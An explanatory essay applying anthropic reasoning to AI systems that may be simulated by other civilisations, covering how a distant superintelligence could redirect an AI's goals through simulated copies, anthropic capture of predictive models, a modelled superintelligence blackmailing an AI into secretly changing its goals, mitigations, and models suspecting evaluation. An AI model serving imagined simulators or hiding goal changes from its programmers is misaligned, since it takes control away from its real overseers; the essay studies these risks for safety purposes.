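# Anthropic reasoning about being simulated or observed by other civilisations, and what it implies about AI values

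## How an observer estimates whether it is simulated, and by whom

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer with certain evidence, allowing for how such observers come about. The word comes from the Greek for "human" and has nothing to do with the AI company of that name. Cosmologists and philosophers developed the method to address questions such as why the constants of physics permit life. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied it to an AI whose inputs might come from the world it seems to live in or from a simulation run by another civilisation. An AI that takes the second possibility seriously has to ask which civilisations could be running the simulation. Several arguments start from that question and draw conclusions about how AI systems will make predictions, whom they will spare and whose values they will respect. These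 arguments all use the same few ideas from probability theory.

The starting point is the selection effect, a bias that arises when the way cases are selected limits which ones can be observed. In *Anthropic Bias*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) borrows an illustration from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone pulls a hundred fish from a pond, all longer than six inches. The catch is no evidence about smaller fish if smaller fish can slip through the net. Observers are subject to a similar filter. The fact that intelligent life arose on Earth does not show that it arises easily, because anyone who asks how easily it arises comes from a planet where it did, whether that happens on one planet in ten or one in a trillion. Bostrom adds that asking intelligent aliens would not help, since all of them would also report life on their home planets.

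### The simulation argument

In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) defines a simulation as a system that someone designs and creates to model another process. Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument concerns simulations detailed enough to contain people. He concludes that at least one of three propositions is true: (1) almost no civilisations at humanity's level reach a "posthuman" stage, at which they could run high-fidelity simulations of their ancestors; (2) almost none of those that reach it want to run such simulations; (3) almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

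The arithmetic is short. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, *g* the fraction of those that run ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. If a simulation holds about as many people as the real history it copies, then the simulated fraction of all such people is

$$\frac{fgN}{fgN+1}$$

If only one civilisation in a thousand gets that far, only one in a thousand of those takes an interest, and each interested one runs a billion simulations, then *fgN* is 1,000 and 99.9% of people with human experiences are simulated. Because *N* could be so large, the simulated fraction is small only if *f* or *g* is very close to zero, and those two cases are the first two alternatives.

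The argument does not single out the third possibility as the true one. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, the astronomer David Kipping (2020) objects that popular versions treat it as if it did. He cites Elon Musk's remark that the odds are a billion to one against our living in base reality, a world that no one is simulating. Such odds come from comparing the number of simulated realities with the single unsimulated one, and this comparison leaves out the possibility that there are no simulations.

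### Counting observers

An observer who knows what fraction of people are in simulations needs a further assumption to estimate its own chance of being in one. The usual choice is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which an observer should reason as if it were picked at random from the observers in its reference class who actually exist. The reference class is the set of observers among whom it counts itself as a random member. Bostrom argues for the rule with the example of a dungeon of a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red, with one prisoner in each. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. Bostrom supports this intuition with a betting argument: if all the prisoners hold the same degree of confidence, any figure other than 90% would let a bookmaker arrange bets that guarantee the group a loss.

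*Against Self-Location* (2024) disputes the step from such cases to simulations because no physical process assigns a person to a real body or a simulated duplicate, as a lottery might assign prisoners to cells. Without such a process, the paper argues, one need not spread one's confidence evenly over the candidates, and it is equally permissible to be nearly sure that one is simulated or that one is not. Bostrom had anticipated this objection, arguing that 90% still looks right even if the prisoners have been in their cells since the beginning of the universe and no one ever shuffled them.

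The betting argument helps Bostrom less than it seems to, because it assumes that the prisoners care about their joint winnings. So the objection probably holds as a claim about what rationality strictly requires. It matters less for forecasting what some AI will conclude, because the AI only has to reason this way, whatever its grounds for doing so. Bostrom himself asks for little more, since he is content if many intelligent people, on reflection, have beliefs that fit SSA.

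Suppose two possible worlds are equally likely. World A has one real observer and no simulations. World B has one real observer and nine simulated ones, and all ten have exactly the same evidence as the observer in A. How likely should an observer with that evidence think it is that they are simulated?

Under SSA, the evidence favours neither world because every observer in both worlds has the same evidence, so each world stays at 50%. The chance of being simulated is 0% in A and 90% in B, so the overall chance is half of 90%, or 45%.

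Kipping's calculation has the same form. He gives equal prior probability to a "physical hypothesis", on which nobody ever simulates conscious beings, and to a rival on which a base civilisation starts a hierarchy of simulations within simulations. If the hierarchy holds *N* simulated realities, the chance of living in one is half of *N*/(*N*+1), which approaches 50% as *N* grows but never reaches it. The fact that humanity has run no such simulations itself hardly changes this result. That observation is certain on the physical hypothesis, and on the rival its probability is (λ−1)/λ in a deep hierarchy, where λ is the number of simulations that each simulating civilisation runs. If λ is 10, the chance of being simulated is about 47%, and with larger values it again approaches 50%. If humanity started running such simulations, the physical hypothesis would be ruled out. Similarly, if an observer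 in the two-world example learns that it lives in B, its chance of being simulated rises from 45% to 90%.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives a different answer from the start, because an observer reasons as if it were picked at random from all possible observers. This favours worlds with more observers like itself. This observer could be any of ten in world B but only one in world A, so the probability of B rises from 50% to 10/11. Nine of the ten in B are simulated, so the probability that this observer is simulated is nine-tenths of 10/11, which is 9/11, or about 82%. Equivalently, the two worlds contain eleven equally likely candidates, and nine of them are simulated.

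Under SIA there is no 50% ceiling. If B contains a million simulated observers, the chance of being simulated is 99.9998% under SIA and just below 50% under SSA. Kipping's result therefore depends on rejecting SIA. He does this without naming it, by setting the probability of finding oneself in some reality at one under both hypotheses, so a hypothesis gains no support from having more observers.

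Both rules have problems. Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. Two physical theories fit the data equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who accepts SIA will be almost certain that the theory with more observers is true before anyone runs the experiment that would decide between them.

SSA has the opposite tendency, as another of Bostrom's cases shows. A machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one man, with a black beard, in a dark room; on heads it creates two men in separate dark rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. While the lights are off, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2. When the lights come on and a man sees that his beard is black, the probability of heads falls to 1/3, because he was certain to have a black beard on tails but had only an even chance of one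 on heads. The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to the whole human population. It says that a human who finds himself early in the order of births should shift towards hypotheses on which few more humans will ever live. Under SIA, the man's probability for heads starts at 2/3 and falls to 1/2. SIA also cancels the shift in the doomsday argument, though Bostrom still rejects SIA.

SSA also needs a reference class, and the 45% depends on which one is chosen. Suppose each world contains ninety more real observers whose evidence is different. If the class includes them, one observer in 91 has the relevant evidence in A and ten in 100 have it in B. The evidence is then about nine times as likely in B, which raises the probability of B to 90% and the chance of being simulated to 81%, almost the SIA figure. Excluding the ninety from the class returns that chance to 45%, and excluding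 simulated minds makes it zero by definition.

Bostrom thinks the exact boundary of the reference class doesn't matter in many applications, but does matter when the number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true. The simulation question is such a case. He thinks rocks are clearly outside the class, because a rock cannot wonder which room it is in. His unclear cases include chimpanzees, people who have never heard of the experiment, and superintelligent computers. An AI that applies the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to itself would therefore be one of the unclear cases.

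Doubts about machine consciousness also matter here. Saad puts the chance that large-scale simulations with conscious minds will become feasible at only about 60%, if nothing halts technological progress over the next century. If, for illustration, that is also the chance that the nine copies in world B are observers at all, and the reasoner knows itself to be conscious, the SSA answer falls from 45% to 27%. The SIA answer falls only from 82% to 73%, because SIA gives more weight to the possibility that the copies are observers. The doubt matters little for a system that merely processes data, and whose copies would process it in the same way, because such a system can receive simulated inputs whether or not it feels anything.

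### Weighting observers by description length

Another approach gives up the head count. It starts from the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after Ray Solomonoff, who introduced it in the 1960s. This is a probability distribution over data in which each program that outputs the data counts for less the longer it is:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *x* is the data so far, written as a string of bits, and *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of that program in bits. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* interprets *M*(*x*) as the probability that the machine's output starts with *x* when fair coin flips supply its input. A particular ten-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up and a particular fifteen-bit program has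 a 1 in 32,768 chance, so five extra bits make a program 32 times less likely.

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the probability that the next bit is a 1 as *M* of the string with a 1 added, divided by *M* of the string as it stands. After 011011011, the short programs that repeat "011" carry most of the weight, so the prediction is a 0. Solomonoff proved that such predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever those probabilities are computable. No computer can calculate *M* exactly, though programs can approximate it better and better, so it serves more as an ideal of inference than as a method. Some researchers think the ideal is itself malign, because much of its weight is on hypotheses containing agents who shape its predictions for their own ends.

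A program that outputs an observer's data has to compute a world and then find the observer in it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter calls the second step observer localisation, and holds that a theory of the universe should be judged on the length of its laws plus the length of the instructions for extracting one observer's experience from what the laws generate. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, explains why this two-part program should be shorter than a direct description of the observer's brain state, which might take something like a petabyte. The laws of physics make a short program even when they generate a vast history, and a locator that picks one brain out of that history is also short by comparison. Each observer then gets a weight of 2^−(world bits + locator bits), and Leuenberger applies this weighting to the simulation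 argument instead of simply counting observers.

In the example of the two worlds, suppose that A and B take equally long programs to generate and that the real observer is equally easy to find in each. Suppose also that each simulated copy takes five more bits to locate, for example because this requires specifying the real world's computer and then the place inside its memory. If each real observer has a weight of 1, each copy has a weight of 1/32, and the nine copies together have a weight of 0.28. The chance of being simulated is then 0.28 divided by 2.28, or about 12%.

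If the simulated copies take no extra bits to find, the probability of being simulated returns to 82%, so in this example SIA is the special case in which every observer is equally easy to find. With a little over two extra bits, the probability falls to 50%. If the simulated copies were five bits *easier* to find than the real observer, perhaps because the simulators had marked them conspicuously, it would be above 99%.

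The number of copies also matters somewhat less. Suppose the only extra information needed to describe a copy is a label for which of the nine it is. The label takes about 3.2 bits, so the nine together weigh exactly as much as one real observer, and the chance is a third. A million copies with twenty-bit labels would weigh no more in total than the nine did. Simulators who want to be taken seriously may therefore do better to make a few copies easy to describe than to run more copies, as they should under SIA.

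An observer could also be weighted by energy instead of description length. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) suggests weighting a mind by the energy of the computation that runs it, because otherwise one could double the number of minds by slicing a computer into two thinner ones. Simulations that use less energy then count for less, but together they could still outweigh real minds. If there are a billion simulated minds for one real one, and each uses a millionth of the energy of a human brain, the simulated minds have a thousand times the real one's weight. Turchin and colleagues also point out that a simulator could deliberately run a wasteful simulation to give it more weight.

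The description-length view is appealing mostly for a technical reason. Infinitely many observers cannot each receive the same positive share of probability, while weights that shrink with description length add up to a finite total. But the view can give two people with identical experiences in the same world very different probabilities because one lives in room 1 and the other in room 1,000,000, which seems a poor guide to who one is. The figures also depend on the choice of universal machine, since that choice affects program length. Any such machine can imitate any other with a fixed translating program, so the lengths differ by at most a constant, but that constant can easily exceed the five bits that separated 82% from 12%. The 12% only illustrates how the rule works, because nobody has measured the locator of a simulated observer, and the shortest programs may not divide neatly into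 a world and a locator at all.

### Three questions at one interface

A program might control the barrier of a loading bay, receiving pictures through a cable and sending back signals to raise or lower the barrier. The other end of the cable may be connected to a camera in a real bay, or to a test computer that draws a bay and logs the signals. The cable is the program's interface, the channel for its inputs and outputs. If the two sources supply identical pictures, the program cannot tell them apart by studying the pictures. It can still reason about how many bays and test computers there are. With one bay and nine test computers, it is in the position of an observer who knows that it lives in world B. The arguments about AI and other civilisations replace the test computer with a civilisation. Many possible sources might drive a single interface, and some of them might exist under different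 laws of physics.

An agent in this position has to work out whether it is simulated, who is simulating it, and what they want. Arguments in this area often settle the first question and then simply assume answers to the other two.

The second question has a general form. Suppose that there are *K*ᵢ simulators of type *i*, and that each produces on average *n*ᵢ observers with exactly my evidence. Given that I am simulated, the probability that a simulator of type *i* is responsible is

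$$P(i)=\frac{K_i\,n_i}{\sum_j K_j\,n_j}$$

If a thousand alien civilisations each simulate two observers whose memories match a given observer's, fifty civilisations descended from humans each simulate twenty, and a single AI simulates seven thousand, then the aliens account for 20% of the matching observers, the human descendants for 10% and the AI for 70%. A type of simulator can therefore be extremely rare and still probably be the one responsible. Only matching observers count, so a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of ocean life adds nothing to the total for an observer who remembers living on land.

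Turchin and colleagues reject the common assumption that the simulators in Bostrom's 2003 argument, which is about ancestor simulations, are our descendants. Someone who concludes that they live in a simulation has much less reason to think its makers resemble humans, since people make computer games full of dragons without having any dragons in their past. Aliens might simulate many possible civilisations to learn how common civilisations are, so neither human extinction nor a human distaste for simulations would reduce the number of simulations to zero. This seems right. Turchin and colleagues also hold that alien simulators are more likely than descendants, but the formula raises a problem for this claim. Descendants could deliberately recreate the twenty-first century, whereas aliens with no record of Earth would have to hit on human history among an enormous number of possible histories,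 so their *n*ᵢ could be tiny even if their *K*ᵢ is huge.

The formula assumes that the counts are known. When they are uncertain, the rules again give different answers. Under SIA, one adds up the expected number of observers for each type across all possible worlds. Under SSA, with a reference class of only those observers who share one's evidence, one calculates each type's share within each world and then averages across worlds. With description lengths, a sum of weights replaces the count. Suppose one kind of simulator certainly exists and produces ten observers like me, while another kind has a 1% chance of existing but produces 100,000 if it does. Ignoring unsimulated observers, the probability that the second kind is simulating me is 99% under SIA and about 1% under SSA. Any argument that relies on improbable but prolific simulators therefore needs something close to SIA.

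One type of simulator that comes up often is a misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals differ from those its makers wanted it to have. For example, if the makers want truthful answers but train a system on the approval of human raters, and it ends up pursuing approval, it is misaligned even if it works flawlessly and bears nobody ill will. A misaligned AI might also be the observer, wondering whether someone is testing it, or it might have taken control of its makers' computers and be running its own simulations.

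Knowing the type of simulator does not settle the third question. Turchin and colleagues discuss simulations that would bring back the dead, simulations of the origin of the first general AI, and simulations built around a single person that need little computing power. Saad's list of possible uses includes research, entertainment, economic activity, manipulation and threats. There is also a selection effect, because simulators are weighted by the number of observers they produce. A purpose that requires thousands of runs will be heavily over-represented relative to how common it is among the aims of all civilisations, so inferring simulators' values requires a separate argument.

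Simulators can also want a simulated observer to act in ways that don't reflect their own values. Historians who hate cruelty may still need their simulated emperor to be as cruel as the real one was. If an AI is 82% sure that it is simulated, thinks there is a 50% chance that any simulator is a misaligned AI, and thinks that one in five misaligned simulators would want it to behave in some particular way, then it assigns a probability of about 8% to such a simulator watching for that behaviour.

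## An AI that is unsure what produces its inputs

Suppose the only rule of the program at the loading bay is to raise the barrier whenever the picture shows a lorry. It can follow this rule without knowing whether a camera or a test computer supplies the pictures. A program with the rule "do what the person who installed the camera wants" has to work out who that person is. If it concludes that there is no camera and engineers at a test site are drawing the pictures, following the same rule means serving the engineers.

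In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an article for the explanatory website Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) asks what such a rule leads to if another civilisation might be producing the AI's inputs. The article concerns AIs designed to "do what I mean" (DWIM). A DWIM system identifies its programmers in its environment, models them, and tries to do what they really wanted, even if they phrased it badly. But it knows its programmers only through its inputs, so in practice its goal is to serve whoever causes those inputs.

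### When the goal depends on who is typing

Suppose an AI on Earth has the goal of doing what the person typing its instructions wants. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, exists too far away to send it a message. The superintelligence simulates many AIs and gives them similar keystrokes. They are so similar to the AI on Earth that none of them, including the one on Earth, can tell by examining itself whether it is in a simulation. The AI on Earth realises this could be happening and looks for the most probable cause of its keystrokes. If it expects 999 simulated AIs for every real one and thinks it is equally likely to be any of them, it will be 99.9% confident that the superintelligence is the cause. It then tries to do what the superintelligence wants, even though it is acting on Earth and its programmers are typing its instructions.

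An AI has less reason than a human to dismiss the idea that it has indistinguishable copies. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that simple simulations of this kind already exist, so we know they are possible for at least some AI agents. An AI could have an accurate picture of the world, know that someone is running copies of it, and still not know which copy it is.

Yudkowsky stresses that the harm comes from the local AI's own model of the distant superintelligence, which never interacts with it directly. The simulations have no physical effect on Earth, but the superintelligence could still have a reason to run them. Yudkowsky says it may use a logical decision theory, which means it treats its choice as also fixing what any accurate predictor of that choice will expect. If the AI on Earth predicts well, it will expect the simulations if the superintelligence runs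 them and not otherwise. An AI that understands this will think the simulations probably exist. The superintelligence would prefer that the AI expect them without its having to run any.

The potential gain is control over the whole region of space that the AI on Earth could influence, and simulating an early AI takes few resources by comparison. If the region is worth a billion times the resources spent on the copies, the plan is worthwhile on average as long as its chance of success is better than one in a billion. An AI about to shape a civilisation's future has more reason to worry than one that operates a loading-bay barrier, because it would be a more attractive target.

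Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default if the AI on Earth meets three conditions. It must see itself as part of the physical world and reason about what causes its sense data. It must think that distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories and care about what happens in its part of the universe. It must also have goals that new beliefs about its environment can redirect.

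Even then, the 99.9% depends on how the AI weighs the copies. Under the description-length rule, nine copies that each take five extra bits to locate weigh only 9/32 as much as the one real AI. An AI certain that they exist would put its chance of being one of them at about 22%, and running more copies might add little. Several superintelligences with different goals could also run copies. If three of them run 500, 300 and 199, the AI puts its chances of being in their respective simulations at about 50%, 30% and 20%, and may end up trying to satisfy all three. That doesn't help the programmers, because the AI's chance of being the real one is still 0.1%. Not every such civilisation need be hostile. A comment on Arbital traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who suggested that a friendly AI might use simulations to influence an unfriendly one.

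### Which goals are exposed

Other designs are exposed in the same way as DWIM. An AI that has to satisfy "the user", or learn someone's values by watching their behaviour, also needs a belief about who is producing the evidence. If an AI's goal refers to nobody, such as making as many paperclips as possible, there is no typist for a simulator to replace, although simulators might still influence the AI by promising it rewards.

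Yudkowsky is wary of DWIM ("do what I mean") designs in which the AI's beliefs about its environment are enough to cause a catastrophe. He would prefer a check that depends on a direct sense event. For example, an AI might be able to carry out a plan only while it receives a signal from a button. A distant superintelligence could make the AI doubt who is pressing the button, but not whether the signal has arrived, and the programmers on Earth could stop the plan by releasing the button.

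The signal has to work as a check on the AI, though, rather than as its goal. If the AI wants to receive as many signals as possible and thinks it is probably in a simulation, it has a reason to please the simulators, because they decide which signals come next.

Yudkowsky later put a threat of this kind into a work of fiction, in which the people of a world called dath ilan have a list of principles for building a limited AI in an emergency. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces the list. One passage imagines an AI tasked with filling a cauldron. The AI considers the possibility that it is inside a box built by hostile aliens, who will give it the worst possible score unless its solution influences its operators in a certain way. It then reasons that the aliens' boxes contain far more copies of it than dath ilan does, so the outcome in dath ilan is hardly worth considering.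 Limiting how bad a score can be makes the threat smaller but doesn't change the number of copies.

### Keeping the AI from thinking about distant minds

Yudkowsky mainly advises that an AI should not think about distant superintelligences at all, unless it is a "Sovereign", an AI built to act autonomously at full scale. A companion article, Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, gives further reasons. An AI that models a hostile superintelligence in enough detail may in effect be running one, which might then escape from the model. The AI could also become vulnerable to blackmail, for instance by a modelled superintelligence that threatens to do something terrible unless the AI changes its own goals and hides the change from its programmers. And a sufficiently detailed model of an alien civilisation might contain conscious beings, whom the AI could harm. No known task requires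 an AI short of a Sovereign to think about any of this, so the article recommends designing the first AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period".

According to the article, this has drawbacks. A sufficiently advanced AI would naturally come across the subject, for instance when considering why humanity sees no sign of aliens (the Fermi paradox). Its designers would have to keep it from pursuing a legitimate question about the universe. They would also have to counteract its instrumental reason to pursue that question, since understanding the universe better is useful for almost any goal.

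The dath ilan list has a broader rule that the AI must not model any other mind in predictively accurate detail. That would block the attack, but it would apparently also rule out DWIM systems, since they work by modelling their programmers. Yudkowsky mentions a milder measure, an alarm that goes off when the AI starts to imagine distant superintelligences working out how to hack it. The AI might also stop and ask for guidance whenever anthropic reasoning is about to change its whole picture of the world. Both measures require someone to recognise the relevant kind of thought inside the AI.

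Two commenters on Arbital object to such precautions. One considers it futile to try to stop sophisticated AIs from considering scenarios that humans can already imagine. The other argues that an AI with so much computing power will need an accurate sense of its own robustness anyway, and that safety researchers who raise crazy-sounding worries will find it harder to get a hearing for better ones. Someone replies that the worry is about a powerful AI whose goals lead it to use only a fraction of its abilities. Such an AI might come to contain a smaller mind that is hostile and has no such limits.

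The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yudkowsky credits with noticing the problem in a security context, makes a different objection in the comments on Arbital. If an AI makes only a few errors because of its beliefs about simulations, people can correct each one and limit the damage. If it is 99.999% convinced that it is in a simulation, it could make tens of thousands of errors, but Christiano would call that a failure of learning, because the AI should have learned the general lesson after wrongly expecting to be in a simulation a hundred times.

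Suppose an AI is 99.999% confident that it is in a simulation, and each occasion on which nothing unusual happens rules out half of the remaining simulation hypotheses, weighted by probability. After seventeen such occasions, its confidence falls to about 43%. But the AI learns nothing from these occasions if the simulators would copy ordinary life faithfully until it makes one irreversible decision. Christiano accepts that even a few errors are serious, because every prediction system could make the same error at once and keep making it until a human steps in.

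A reply in the same discussion questions whether the belief is an error. If the AI is good enough at predicting the superintelligence to see through a bluff, the superintelligence will actually run the million copies. Training that removes only false beliefs would then leave this one in place. Christiano thinks that giving every observer equal weight is already a critical failure of learning, and that calling such beliefs "true" or "false" assumes too much philosophy. On safety, the reply has the stronger argument, because the programmers need an AI that works for them even if the copies exist.

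### Acting as if there were no simulation

An AI might believe that it is probably in a simulation and still act as if it were not. Suppose it puts the chance of being in a simulation at 99.9%, and a good decision is worth one unit there but a million units in the real world. The simulation then contributes about one unit to the expected value of deciding well, and the real world contributes a thousand, so the AI should choose as if it were in the real world. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) likewise suggests that an AI may get the highest expected value by ignoring the simulation hypothesis.

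The result depends on what the AI values. *Achilles Heels* also mentions the idea that an AI is more likely to act on a belief that it is in a simulation if it can achieve its goal almost completely. If a full cauldron is worth one unit whether it is real or simulated, the real world no longer has a million times more at stake, so the AI acts on its 99.9% belief that it is in a simulation. The dath ilan principles keep all utilities between 0 and 1 so that no outcome looks enormously better or worse than the others, but this limit also makes it harder for the AI to disregard a simulation it considers probable.

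A decision made inside a simulation can also affect the world outside it. In Newcomb's problem, a participant can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that holds a smaller sum. A predictor puts a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects the participant to take that box alone. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a predictor that works by simulating the participant's thoughts. A participant who cares only about its own fate should assume that it is the real one if it expects the simulated version to disappear soon after deciding, whatever the decision. But the simulated participant's choice determines whether the real box contains the money. An AI that cares about more than its own survival would have to take such effects into account.

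One comment on *our reality a simulation run by a paperclip maximizer* argues that even exact simulations of an agent can be irrelevant to what it should decide, mattering no more than if someone wrote down a very large number that happened to encode the agent's mind. If so, the agent and its copies can't determine what to do just from what most of them experience.

All these answers are easier to apply if the AI already knows what it values. Many proposals have it learn this from people, for example by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their behaviour. Simulators could interfere with this learning by filling their simulation with figures who look and behave like the AI's users but whose true values are the simulators' own. An AI on Earth that thinks it is probably in such a simulation would conclude that the person in front of it probably wants what the simulators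 want. It can't set this conclusion aside on the grounds that more is at stake in the real world, because it does not yet know which outcomes matter.

One solution is for the AI to treat the policy of ignoring simulation hypotheses as part of how it learns. Copies that follow this policy inside a simulation will learn the wrong values from simulated users. The AI on Earth follows it too, but its users are real, so it learns the right values. The simulators can influence the AI on Earth only if it considers hypotheses about them when learning.

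This seems right, but someone has to specify which hypotheses to ignore, and a simulation hypothesis is hard to define formally. A definition that is too narrow will miss simulation hypotheses that take a different form. If it is too broad, it might exclude ordinary truths, such as the fact that engineers are testing the AI on a computer. It is also conceivable that the AI ought to care about its simulators if they made it.

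### Two ways to think of a camera

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, raise a similar worry about systems that have no users to serve. A predictive model, in their sense, just predicts what a data source will show. They call the source a "camera", even if it produces text. A language model's camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training data, from people writing online to software collecting, filtering and encoding the text.

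People can use such a model by giving it a condition, such as the opening of a research report, and having it predict the rest. To do this, the model has to infer what kind of world would produce that opening. Hubinger and colleagues hope to get useful AI safety research by asking for the work of human researchers under favourable circumstances. They discuss conditions as drastic as a nuclear war that halts AI development but leaves enough researchers alive to keep working.

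A model might represent its camera as a specific physical process in today's world and be unsure only about the details. A camera in a simulation would then be a different camera, and what it showed would not affect the model's predictions about its own camera, however many simulated cameras there were.

The model might instead treat the nature of its camera as another unknown and consider any process that could have produced its data. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method based on the universal prior, does this. One hypothesis is then that a simulated camera produces the data. If the model assigns this hypothesis a high probability, it will try to predict what the simulators will show. It could predict, in the words of Hubinger and colleagues, that "the world is suddenly altered by the agents who run the simulation".

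A model might be trained to predict the pictures from a camera above a harbour. Suppose some simulators run a harbour that looks exactly the same up to noon today, and plan to replace the next picture with a page of instructions. The model predicts boats if it understands its camera as the physical device above the harbour, but if it understands the camera as whatever produces its inputs, it gives some probability to the page of instructions, and outputs that page if the probability is high enough. The simulators would then have changed what people at the real harbour read, despite having no connection to it. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture, meaning the influence that possible simulators gain over an AI because it gives some probability to being in their simulation.

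Training might not determine whether a model learns to consider that a simulation could be producing its inputs. As long as no simulator has interfered with the data, the model makes the same predictions about the training examples either way, and earns the same score. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model would not use capacity on the simulation hypothesis, since it doesn't need it to do well in training. But they doubt this, because a model that learns a very general method of searching for explanations would consider simulations too. A model might also dismiss simulators on principle, as an agent might refuse to give in to blackmail, but training for that could turn a pure predictor into something more like an agent. The researchers conclude that being confident about this will probably require a way to inspect what the model has learned.

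### The probability floor

If a model does consider simulations, an unlikely condition can make it suspect one. Let *s* be its credence that it is in a simulation before it receives the condition *C*. Let *q* be the probability that simulators would produce the condition, and *p* the probability that it would come about in the real world. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds after the model receives the condition:

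$$\frac{P(\text{simulation}\mid C)}{P(\text{reality}\mid C)}=\frac{s\,q}{(1-s)\,p}$$

Suppose the model's initial credence that its data are simulated is 1 in 10,000, the condition has a probability of 1 in a million in the real world, and simulators would be certain to produce it, so *q* is 1. The simulation explanation then has a weight of 1 in 10,000, and the real-world explanation has a weight of just under 1 in a million, which makes the odds about 100 to 1 in favour of simulation. The model's credence that its data are real falls from 99.99% to about 1%, and its predictions change accordingly.

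The two explanations are equally probable when the condition's real-world probability is about 1 in 10,000, the same as the initial credence. This is the floor that Hubinger and colleagues describe, and below it, simulation is more likely. To keep the probability of simulation to 1% or less, users could ask only about conditions with a real-world probability of at least about 1 in 100. Even then, if each answer has an independent 1% chance of coming from the simulation hypothesis, a hundred answers will include one on average. The probability of simulation stays at 1 in 10,000 even for an everyday condition that simulators and the real world produce equally often.

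Much depends on the assumption that simulators would produce the condition freely. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar assumption for a neighbouring danger, in which the model suspects that a malign superintelligence already exists and is arranging what people observe. They say that such a superintelligence could probably produce whatever observation people ask about, and that the floor falls if it is less likely to do so. Applied to simulators, with the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives:

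| Probability that simulators produce the condition | Probability of simulation, given the condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% |

In the last row, the simulators copy ordinary history, so the event is as rare in their simulations as it is in reality. Seeing it is therefore no evidence that the model is in such a simulation.

Suppose instead that only 1% of the initial credence goes to simulators who want to influence the model, and the other 99% to faithful historians. The manipulators then have a weight of 1 in a million, about the same as the real world, while the historians have about 1 in ten billion, so the model considers it about equally likely that its data are real and that someone is manipulating it. Because of this selection effect, the risk depends mostly on the model's credence in simulators who would deliberately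 produce the condition.

Hubinger and colleagues give a lucky result from a random number generator as an example of something that might conveniently happen in a simulation. They also discuss using such results to avoid self-fulfilling predictions, which can occur when a model's predictions affect the world. People might commit to ignoring the predictor whenever the generator produces a certain number, then ask the model what would happen in that case. If the number is twenty zeros in a row from a generator of ones and zeros, its probability is about 1 in a million, the same as in the worked example.

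The people in the predicted world may become suspicious too. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company that asks a predictive model to generate an interview with a successful chief executive such as Bill Gates, and follows his advice. The simulated Gates might notice that someone is using his answers to run a company, and conclude that he is in a simulation. If he then behaved differently from the real Gates, for instance by trying to influence the world outside, the prediction would be less accurate.

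More likely conditions would reduce these risks but give users less control over which world the model predicts, and the research plan relies on that control. For the suspected superintelligence, users can instead train the model only on data from an earlier time, when such a system was less likely to exist. This does not help against simulation, because simulators can reproduce the past as easily as the present.

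### What language models do

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured a language model's credence that another civilisation is simulating it, or tested whether such a credence sets a minimum for the probabilities it predicts. A few observations suggest that models do allow for other explanations of unlikely text. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues reported that an OpenAI model often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, though, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100.

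*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar reaction from Google's Gemini 3. The model's instructions correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025. Gemini took this date to be in the future, did not believe that GPT-5 was a real model, and treated the user's factual newsletter as fiction. *Gemini's hypothetical present* describes Gemini considering whether the system clock is wrong, or whether the user wants a forecast that reads like current news. It nearly always reaches a reasonable answer, but takes a lot of effort to get there.

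These are anecdotes, and in all of them the suspected source of the text is a person on Earth. The formula suggests why a model might suspect a person first. Suppose a model starts with a 1 in 100 chance that a person invented its input as a prompt, and the other figures are as before. After seeing a one-in-a-million condition, it would put the chance of an invented prompt at about 99%, of a simulation at about 1%, and of a real event at about 0.01%. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to deal with the suspicion of prompts anyway, because a model that merely predicts the rest of a prompt is not very useful. Removing that suspicion would leave simulation as the leading explanation.

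Some researchers have looked for references to simulation in the reasoning of AI agents. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task, labels agents that suspect an evaluation separately from agents that only treat their environment as simulated. Agents in the second group mostly notice that the clock moves forward with each action, and do not treat the people or data as built for them. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), the model Grok 4.7 called its setting a simulation in 54 of 72 runs before any attack began, compared with 6 of 84 for Grok 4.6. Mentioning it did not by itself make the agents behave more safely. The agents were right that they were in a simulation, but human researchers had built it, so the result is not evidence about whether they would defer to distant simulators.

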